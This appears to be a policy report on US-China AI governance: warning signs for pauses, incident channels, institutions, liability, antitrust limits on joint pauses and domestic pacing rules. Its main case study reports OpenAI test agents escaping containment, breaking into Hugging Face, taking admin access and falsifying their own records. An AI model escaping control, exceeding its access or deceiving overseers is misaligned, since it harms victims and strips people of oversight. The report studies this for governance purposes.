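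Unofficial talks have gone on for longer. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds since October 2019 and published three reports on AI terminology. Rivals need shared terms because they cannot limit "superintelligence" if each means something different by it. In the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao cites problems of verification and a lack of strategic trust as obstacles to deeper military cooperation. Sun would build on existing principles before attempting substantive military talks, while Xiao Qian proposes joint discussions of AI evaluation and safety testing. Such discussions could help the two sides choose what to limit, but participants cannot commit either government.

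### Could a pact work without trust?

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks the two governments could agree on what would be a catastrophe without seeking shared values. Neither wants AI that copies itself, evades oversight or helps someone make a biological weapon. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as a sharp rise in how much AI research AI does by itself, or repeated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. When the signs showed danger growing faster than the safeguards, both would slow or pause specified kinds of development.

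Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheaters be likely enough to get caught, and face serious enough consequences, that complying makes sense. Coe and Vaynman's model supports this, since a workable deal in it never requires perfect monitoring. The history of arms control also supports it. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could limit missiles despite distrusting each other because satellites had made trust less necessary.

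The warning signs would be much harder to see than missile silos. Rivals may notice a new data centre, but the share of a company's research that AI performs is known mainly to that company. Anthropic let METR study this share but redacted most of the best evidence, and a rival government could expect to see even less.

Wagman's plan also doesn't settle how the gains would be divided. A pause preserves whatever lead exists when it begins. If the warning came while American developers were ahead, China would have reason to dispute it or to demand chips in return for stopping. If China had just caught up, Washington might suspect that the pause was meant to help China. Fear of catastrophe would overcome these objections only if both governments feared it more than being second. Wagman has worked on enforcement at the Financial Action Task Force, one of Ho and colleagues' models for the Governance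 Organization. But a body of that kind can put much more pressure on a country that depends on foreign banks than on the United States or China.

The two governments might find it easier to agree on the warning signs now, while neither can be sure who will be ahead when those signs appear. An American government confident of keeping its lead would gain little from waiting, because a later pause would preserve a larger lead only if China still agreed to pause.

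## Who would coordinate governments in an AI emergency?

Agreeing on warning signs in advance helps only if governments learn in time that one has appeared. Governments could take months to negotiate a slowdown, but they might have only hours or days to act together if a model escapes its developer's control.

An AI emergency is an event in which AI causes serious harm across borders, or appears about to, faster than governments can negotiate a response. It could take several forms:

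- A model acts outside its developer's control and breaks into computers in several countries.
- Criminals or a state use AI to launch a cyberattack that spreads as quickly as WannaCry did and changes its methods as defenders respond.
- A government wrongly concludes that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI, and considers sabotaging the rival's data centres before it is too late.

In the false-alarm case, no AI has malfunctioned, but the government's reaction could do more damage than a real malfunction. One kind of emergency can also lead to another. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

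Responding to an emergency involves six tasks, roughly in this order.

| Task | What it involves | Who does it today |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Noticing that something is wrong | Security teams at developers and victims, sometimes outside researchers |
| Notify | Telling those at risk and their governments | Developers and victims, often by choice; some laws require reports of the worst incidents |
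| Attribute | Finding out whose model is responsible and whether anyone directed it | Developers and victims, from their own records; police and intelligence agencies |
| Contain | Stopping the model and closing the routes it used | Each company on its own systems; no international body can give orders |
| Reassure rivals | Convincing other governments that they are not under attack | Leaders and diplomats, case by case |
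| Recover | Repairing systems and fixing the flaws | Victims, developers and software suppliers |

A warning also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but nobody had told the crews.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own response, so the record of who knew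 what comes mainly from the two companies. The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report, published in August.

| Date (2026) | Who learned what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages, and agents reaching the internet, without permission | The people who led the response in July did not grasp how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's responders, who traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
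| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, told its supplier about the flaw and resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face; OpenAI did not notice | The tests continued |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion but did not know whose model was behind it | It shut the intruder out, told law enforcement and published an account |
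| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of the intrusion | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The companies compared evidence and found that it matched | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | The White House began publicly monitoring the incident |

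Some of this is disputed. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites a Reuters report in which two people said that OpenAI recognised its agent on 16 July, when Hugging Face published its account. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

Whichever date is used, the first alarms came weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It did act on an alert on 19 July, but responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the test, and in that time agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

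Governments played a small part. Reuters reported that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI got in touch. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation. OpenAI's table of key events does not list any notice to a government.

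The law may not have required a report. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They wrote in July, when it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had worked on ways to falsify their own records, which strengthens the case for deception but does not settle whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to Mission Local, a California official told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The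 state's government sued OpenAI over the break-in in November.

OpenAI and Hugging Face managed without much help from governments because both were American and willing to work together, and because the damage was limited. In OpenAI's first public statement, Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

### If the victim had been Chinese

AI incidents have already crossed borders. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In another case, agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers discovered the takeover before OpenAI or the EU's AI Office did. Australia and Germany are American allies, so neither had much reason to suspect an attack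 by the United States.

If the agents had instead broken into a Chinese cloud company on 11 July, Chinese investigators would have found a skilled, coordinated attack that seemed to come from the United States. If Beijing had called Washington three days later, American officials could truthfully have denied knowing about it, since OpenAI itself did not make the connection until 20 July. But Beijing would have had little reason to believe them.

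To give a useful answer, the American government would have needed an office that could ask every frontier developer whether the attack came from its systems and get a reply within hours. The developers would have needed good enough records to answer. The two sides would then have needed to compare evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face did this within a day by checking which passwords and keys the intruder had taken, but a Chinese company might hesitate to give an American one a list of its stolen credentials.

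The agents' own records would have been imperfect proof. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They had so many long transcripts that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A suspicious government would probably want its own experts to examine the originals.

Containment would have involved other companies too. The agents had used accounts on four outside services, and in a cross-border case some of these might be in third countries. OpenAI could stop its own test but could not order anyone else to act. Confirming that the model had stopped was also difficult. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family of models was shut down. An American president who relied on that report to assure Xi Jinping that day that the danger was over would have been wrong, because OpenAI later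 found another version, which it shut down on 29 July.

Investigators may also lack suitable tools. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. Governments could arrange access to such a model before an emergency at little cost.

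### The American-Chinese incident channel

In September 2026, Xi's state visit to Washington produced an agreement that might help in an AI emergency. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and China's State Council announced the same for "AI incidents", as ChinaTechNews reports. "SI" stands for super intelligence, Donald Trump's name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House claimed both sides had agreed to use this term, but that the Chinese statement did not use it.

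The governments also set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". China said the next session would be held in November, while the White House said it would be held by November. Official contact had been sparse until then. The last official dialogue on AI was in May 2024, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

Neither statement defines an incident. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The statements also leave open who would answer, how quickly, and whether a government must report its own companies' accidents or may wait to be asked. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Officials might have decided that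 the Hugging Face break-in did not meet that definition. The American government also seems to want a narrow arrangement, since Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

By mid-November there was still no clear sign that the channel worked. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported on 12 November that the governments were developing the "proposed" channel, which would cover serious incidents involving either country's models. A delay of seven weeks is not alarming in itself. The Moscow-Washington hotline opened ten weeks after the two governments signed the agreement in 1963, although they had already settled who would be at each end.

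### What earlier arrangements required

Older arrangements for nuclear weapons, warships, reactors and disease vary in how much they specify.

| Arrangement | What triggers it | What the parties must do | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington hotline, 1963 | An "emergency", which the agreement does not define | Keep the link working and deliver messages promptly to the head of government | Leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 |
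| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | American and Soviet warships or military aircraft operating near each other | Keep clear, signal intentions, avoid mock attacks, share information on collisions and meet every year | Dangerous encounters became rarer, but Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in 1988 |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | An accident that may spread significant radiation to another country | Notify affected states at once, directly or through the IAEA, and supply details | Japan reported the Fukushima accident in 2011; no state has accepted responsibility for a radioactive cloud over Europe in 2017 |
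| WHO emergency declarations, under rules adopted in 2005 | An unusual health event that may spread internationally | Assess it within 48 hours and notify the WHO within another 24; the WHO's head may then declare an emergency | The WHO declared eight emergencies from 2009 to 2024, with varied effects |

The hotline worked with almost no rules because it connected two leaders who controlled the forces they were discussing. In June 1967, after Israel attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the area. He could explain their mission because he commanded them. A president calling about an escaped AI model would instead depend on what its developer had found out and chosen to pass on.

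The Incidents at Sea Agreement gave American and Soviet naval officers rules to follow every day and yearly meetings where each side could complain before anger built up. The meetings continued even when relations between the governments were poor. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a similar habit of talking. Regular meetings about small AI incidents would also show whether the two sides used the same words for the same events.

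The 1986 convention bases the duty to notify on an accident's effect abroad, so a government cannot avoid the duty by calling the accident minor at home. States wrote the convention after workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the disaster. AI incidents are harder to detect from abroad. Investigators can measure and trace radiation, but Hugging Face studied its attacker closely and still could not identify the model. An AI convention would therefore depend more on honest reports from the developer's home country.

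The WHO can act on information from sources other than governments, and its head can declare an emergency over the objections of the country concerned. But its deadlines suit diseases, which usually spread more slowly than software. A government that took the full 72 hours allowed could have reported the Hugging Face break-in only as it was ending. Declaring an emergency can take much longer. Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but the WHO didn't declare an emergency until August.

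Crisis communication between the United States and China has a worse record than the Moscow hotline. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, senior Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls for hours. The two countries agreed on a direct line between their defence ministries in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then a senior White House official, said that hotlines with China rang endlessly in empty rooms. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

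These failures probably have more than one cause. Chinese officials may be unable to speak until their leaders have settled on a position. Agreed procedures could help by authorising someone to confirm basic facts. But in 2023 China refused the call in protest, and it could do the same with an AI channel. It would have more reason to answer if its own companies were under attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which would matter if either mistook an AI incident for the start of a war.

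### Could an existing institution take charge?

Chatham House argues that no international institution yet appears well suited to handling a global AI crisis. Most cannot compel powerful states or companies to act. The UN works by consensus, which can weaken its agreements, and it lacks the necessary speed and technical expertise. Spending cuts have made this worse, and the United States has withdrawn from the WHO. Governments also increasingly disagree about basic facts and whose evidence to trust, so they might not even agree that an emergency was under way.

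Most of these weaknesses concern making and enforcing rules, which is harder than passing on a warning. Governments usually benefit from learning about an escaped model, and the government whose company lost control of it benefits if others don't mistake the accident for an attack. That government may still be tempted to hide an embarrassing failure, as the Soviet Union was at first after Chernobyl. But states agreed on the early notification convention within five months of that disaster, without giving the IAEA any power to punish states that failed to report an accident.

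Some channels for sharing warnings already exist. Computer emergency teams from many countries have exchanged information through a common forum since 1990. In 2024, the UN opened a directory of diplomats and technical staff whom states can contact about cyber incidents. These people could pass on a notice about an AI-enabled attack, and many would know what to do with it. But they could not order a developer to end an experiment, and few have studied how AI models behave.

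The Chatham House argument is much stronger on containment. If a model were running on computers in ten countries, each government would have to get the companies in its territory to shut it down. Any country that refused might leave a copy running. During COVID-19, a WHO declaration could not make governments act together, and a declaration about AI would also need companies to cooperate.

Rivals would also need reassurance, and an international official may be the wrong person to offer it. A Chinese leader who feared an American attack would want to hear from the American president. But technical staff at an independent body could help by confirming part of the president's account, for example that the attack came from a company's test environment.

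Of the four institutions Ho and colleagues propose, the Governance Organization would be the natural one to receive incident reports, since the IAEA receives them for nuclear accidents. It would need staff on duty day and night, a severity scale that governments had accepted beforehand, and the right to warn countries without the consent of all its members. Ho and colleagues' proposal includes none of these. The organization could be useful before the United States and China agreed to limit their AI development, because a warning system does not require such limits.

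### Would reporting give away secrets?

A developer may not want rivals to know what its unreleased models can do. A government may worry that a report on an incident will reveal how its networks work or how it detected the attack. Describing an unrepaired software flaw could also help others exploit it.

An early warning need not contain much of this. It could give the time, the kind of system affected, signs that would help others recognise the attack, and a contact for questions. OpenAI told the software's supplier about the first flaw on 6 July, well before it understood what its agents were doing, so repairs could begin without a public description. Arnold and Llerena suggest starting with a simple notice when a full report would hinder the response, and asking for details later. The 1986 convention lets a state provide information in confidence, and the EU's AI Act allows European authorities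 to share confidential information with countries that sign suitable agreements. But some American state laws restrict what officials can pass on from companies' assessments of AI they use internally.

The METR investigation suggests that outsiders can learn a good deal without publishing trade secrets. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and kept the right to remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. But they were American researchers whom OpenAI had invited, and they published six weeks after the break-in. Chinese officials would not get that access, and in an emergency they could not wait six weeks for a report.

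Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in a false alarm. If China believed that an American company was days from superintelligence, the most convincing reassurance would be evidence of what the company's best model could and could not do, which is also the information the American government would most want to protect. The American government would face the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe for arms inspections, with less time to find a compromise. The two governments could prepare by agreeing on a few questions that an inspector might answer without seeing the model.

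### Is a hotline without procedures worth having?

The 1963 hotline shows that a link between leaders can be valuable with hardly any procedures, particularly when they need to explain their intentions, such as during a false alarm. The United States and the Soviet Union added duties later, agreeing in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The new American-Chinese channel could develop in the same way, and it would be a mistake to wait for complete procedures before opening it.

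For an escaped model or a fast cyberattack, the lack of procedures matters more. Whoever answers the other government's call must be able to find the right developer, ask it to stop a model and report back before that government has decided how to respond. Regular drills would show whether this works. A drill could give both governments the evidence that Hugging Face had on 13 July and measure how long they take to identify OpenAI as the developer. This would be a better test than the messages that Moscow hotline operators exchanged around the clock, which showed only that the line was open.

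## Can an international body control private AI developers?

An official who traces an escaped model to its developer still needs the legal power to make the company stop the model. The company's home government usually has that power or can pass a law to get it. An international body does not, because treaties bind states, and a company normally has to obey a treaty only once a state has turned it into domestic law.

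Controlling companies is a separate problem from managing rivalry between states. The United States and China could agree on a limit, both want to keep it, and still fail because a company exceeded it before their officials noticed. Governments owned the missiles they promised to limit in nuclear arms control, whereas companies own most of the data centres used for AI, employ the researchers and know most about the models. Ho and colleagues nonetheless treat companies mainly as suppliers of models.

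Governments can act forcefully toward AI developers in their own countries when they want to. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that the Trump administration created a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models. The administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. But no treaty required this, and other governments cannot check how officials apply secret rules. Unless they merge the companies into one project, governments have four main legal ways to apply a treaty's obligations to a company.

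### Making states answer for their companies

When governments negotiated the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Soviet Union wanted only states to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow private companies too. As a compromise, Article VI lets companies take part but requires a state to authorise and continually supervise them, and that state bears international responsibility for what they do. An AI treaty on this model would make the United States answerable to other governments if an American company's AI agents broke into their computers.

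The treaty does not say how strict the supervision must be. In 2017, American regulators refused to let the start-up Swarm launch four satellites because they feared the satellites would be too small to track. Swarm launched them on an Indian rocket anyway, and the regulators later fined it $900,000. A fine of that size would be small for a company that had trained a dangerous model without permission, and it would come too late. States also accepted this responsibility when hardly any private companies operated in space, whereas the United States would now be accepting it for some of the most valuable companies in the world.

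Governments have lighter duties under the rules for deep-sea mining. A company that wants to explore the international seabed needs a state to sponsor it. In 2011, an international tribunal advised that the sponsor must pass suitable laws and make serious efforts to enforce them, but is not liable for damage if it has done so. Governments may find this easier to accept, though it can leave victims without compensation. The tribunal also held poor countries to the same standard as rich ones, so that companies could not seek out sponsors with weaker rules.

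Companies can still turn to countries that have not joined a treaty. In April 2025, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with exploration contracts that Nauru and Tonga sponsored, applied through a subsidiary for a US permit to mine the international seabed. The United States has never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea. An AI developer might likewise move to a country outside an AI treaty. If the United States did not join, most frontier developers would not need to move, because they are already based there.

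### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each country's AI regulation met a common standard. Members would ban imports of goods that used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Companies would then have a reason to want good regulation at home, because they would lose foreign customers without it.

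Aviation already works partly like this. In May 2021, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lowered Mexico's safety rating after finding that the country's regulator did not meet ICAO's standards. Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the rating was restored in September 2023, even if their own aircraft were safe.

Few countries could put the same pressure on the United States, because their own companies depend on American AI. The import ban would also be hard to apply, because customs officers can see where an aircraft comes from but not which model helped to design a car or write its software. A country could also pass good rules to keep its certificate, then fail to enforce them against a favoured company. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it excludes a developer's work for its country's military.

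### Making the operator pay

Conventions from 1960 and 1963 make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident regardless of fault. Victims claim from the operator alone, so they do not have to prove that a supplier's faulty valve was to blame. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security. In return, states may cap what it has to pay.

A similar rule for AI would make whoever runs a model pay for the harm it does, even if a contractor set up the test environment badly. Insurers would then have their own reasons to inspect developers, which would help governments with few experts.

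But victims of a nuclear accident can usually tell which reactor failed, whereas Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, thousands of people can run it, and the law would have to decide which of them is the operator. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a company worth $1 trillion has no more to lose from a $50 trillion catastrophe than from a $1 trillion one. Liability conventions also depend on states joining them. The Soviet Union belonged to neither nuclear convention when Chernobyl exploded, and it paid other countries nothing.

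### Signing up the companies themselves

Companies do not normally join treaties, but they can sign contracts with an international body. Deep-sea mining companies sign them with the International Seabed Authority, which can suspend or end a contract if a company breaks its terms. The Authority has this power because it grants the right to explore. The Governance Organization would need to control something that developers wanted as much, such as the supply of chips, and only governments could give it that control.

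Private agreements can also be binding. After a factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing companies signed an agreement with trade unions on inspections and repairs. The unions could take a company to arbitration, and one company settled for more than $2 million. But several large American retailers stayed out and set up a looser scheme of their own.

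So far, AI companies have signed an agreement with only one government, and it is much weaker than international control. In September 2026, six companies agreed to a White House accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it did, the companies would answer to an American regulator, and other governments would still have no say.

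### What companies have done on their own

A company can change its own safety policy when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic's policy once committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Critics cited that decision in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

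By June, Anthropic instead said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The company argued that pausing alone would only change which developer was in front.

Employees made a similar argument on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed for a slowdown, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It does not call for a slowdown now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signatures. In an early tally, 546 came from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly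 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff. Elon Musk's xAI was absent. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so two of the leading developers have now asked governments for help with something they say they cannot do alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also paused work for short periods. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed similar incidents that month and also paused. Both companies largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress.

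In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced another delay in late November, which did not follow an incident. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its parameters. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

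The delay may be substantial for Anthropic, but it does little to slow the field. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay's length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continued during the delay.

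Amodei argues that a company can usefully act alone because others copy good practices, partly to compete for the same recruits. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees, and the White House accord then advocated similar steps for the industry. This fits his argument, though the summer's break-ins may have influenced the accord more. Companies can also copy an evaluator scheme without losing ground to rivals, whereas a long pause would set them back.

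### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Companies that try to solve this problem by agreeing to slow down may break competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead explains that a joint pause could fall into this category, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop and release products. Safety might not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

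The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until it was safe to continue. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and a great deal if they sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. A plaintiff would also use the duties, checks and penalties that would make a pause credible as evidence that an agreement existed.

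On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them, arguing that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety discussions, while Altman had replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Stan notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements (*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The case may fail because agreeing publicly on social media is far from making a detailed pact, but it gives company lawyers a reason to advise silence.

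*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was doing so for a second time, pausing training after agents escaped another test environment. The law therefore permits pauses by a single company, which do least to slow the field, but leaves the legality of more useful joint pauses in doubt.

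Politicians have given the companies conflicting signals. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. But state legislators cannot waive federal antitrust law. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked the federal agencies to define safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. Felstead thinks new guidance would help but legislation would be cleaner. If a statute required developers to stop at a certain level of capability, companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring.

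One advantage of going through governments is that states could write a treaty into their own law and require a coordinated pause, which companies may be unable to arrange themselves.

### What one government could require

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposes that the United States regulate frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Outside experts would test the models, and the government could block the release of any that posed unacceptable risks. But a rule about releases would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face during an internal test. To slow AI research itself, a government has to regulate what happens inside AI companies.

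AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in August 2026, offers four ways to do that.

| Rule | Suggested level | Intended effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute in use serves outside customers | Leaves none for training new models | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Leaves 5% for making models more capable | Gains most of its extra time early, before the greatest danger |
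| Lag on research tools | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may help with AI research | Keeps the newest models from speeding up work on their successors | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | About 1% existential risk per company per month | Rewards whatever lowers the risk, including a slower pace | Depends on the judgement of outside assessors |

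If the government needed to act at once, it would start with the pause, then move to either the compute shares or the lag, and adopt the cap on risk when assessors were ready. The group's members are confident that strict pacing would be worthwhile by the time companies would rather lose all their human programmers than their AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

Publication makes the 25% share enforceable. An auditor would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, since much research does both. A company that has to publish its results gains little by cheating, because its rivals get the benefit of work it paid for. The AI Futures Project would start at about 5% and raise the share once the rules worked. In its modeling, it assumes that some of the safety work would still make AI more capable, by as much as if the company had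 spent another 5% of its compute on capabilities research.

The 1% monthly cap still allows a high total risk. In the paper's illustration, AI development at full speed carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation could cut this to about 40% without letting China get ahead. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the total would reach 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%, after 18 months and about 66% after three years. A monthly cap therefore keeps the total low only if the dangerous period is short or the cap tightens over time, and slowing down makes the period longer. The paper calls the threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

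Domestic rules also work only for a limited time. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up about a year after the United States stopped. An international agreement could last for years or even decades, which is the main reason to extend the rules abroad.

### Which rules could cross borders?

Countries could most easily agree to have companies publish safety research, because other governments can read what a company has published and a country loses little if its rivals publish nothing. The Center for American Progress argues that even one-sided publication could help the United States, because Chinese developers might use the research to make their own models safer.

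The other compute rules would need data-centre checks like those Harack and colleagues propose. The AI Futures Project likewise expects an international version to need new hardware, such as devices that monitor data-centre networks, and a way to deal with chips outside the agreement. Governments would also have to agree on a definition of "outside customer" that prevents a state laboratory from counting its own country's army as one.

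A nine-month lag particularly needs to be in a treaty. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead over China at four to eight months, so if only the United States adopted the lag, its researchers could be working with weaker AI than their Chinese competitors. The lag is simple to write into a treaty, but checking compliance means finding out what researchers use their models for, which is as hard as checking any other limit on research.

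The cap on risk would be the hardest to harmonise, because the United States and China would both have to accept the same assessors' judgement of their companies. A long-lasting agreement would at least give the two countries time to develop a common method.

American rules might have to come before international control of private developers. Before the September talks, a post from China's state television set conditions for discussing AI with the United States. One was that Washington first prove its rules were equally effective against its own companies, and the post suggested third-party audits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that the United States could not pause because China would not. Public rules with independent auditors would help meet the Chinese condition, but China could not examine a secret licensing system.

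### Control by courts

California tried another approach on 16 November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state claims the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A lawsuit can address conduct that AI-specific laws may not cover, such as a break-in below the threshold for mandatory reporting. It can also force a company to hand over evidence, and a large judgment would influence other developers.

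Courts act after the harm, though, and may take years. California's courts also have much more power over OpenAI, which is based there, than they would have over a developer in Shanghai. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company, the Chinese government might not have been willing to leave the matter to American judges. Courts also don't set a single pace for the industry. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI faced one lawsuit for having too few safeguards and another for agreeing to slow down.

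### Would regulation protect the largest companies?

Three days after Amodei's September essay, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry" to protect their position (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration dismissed the request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

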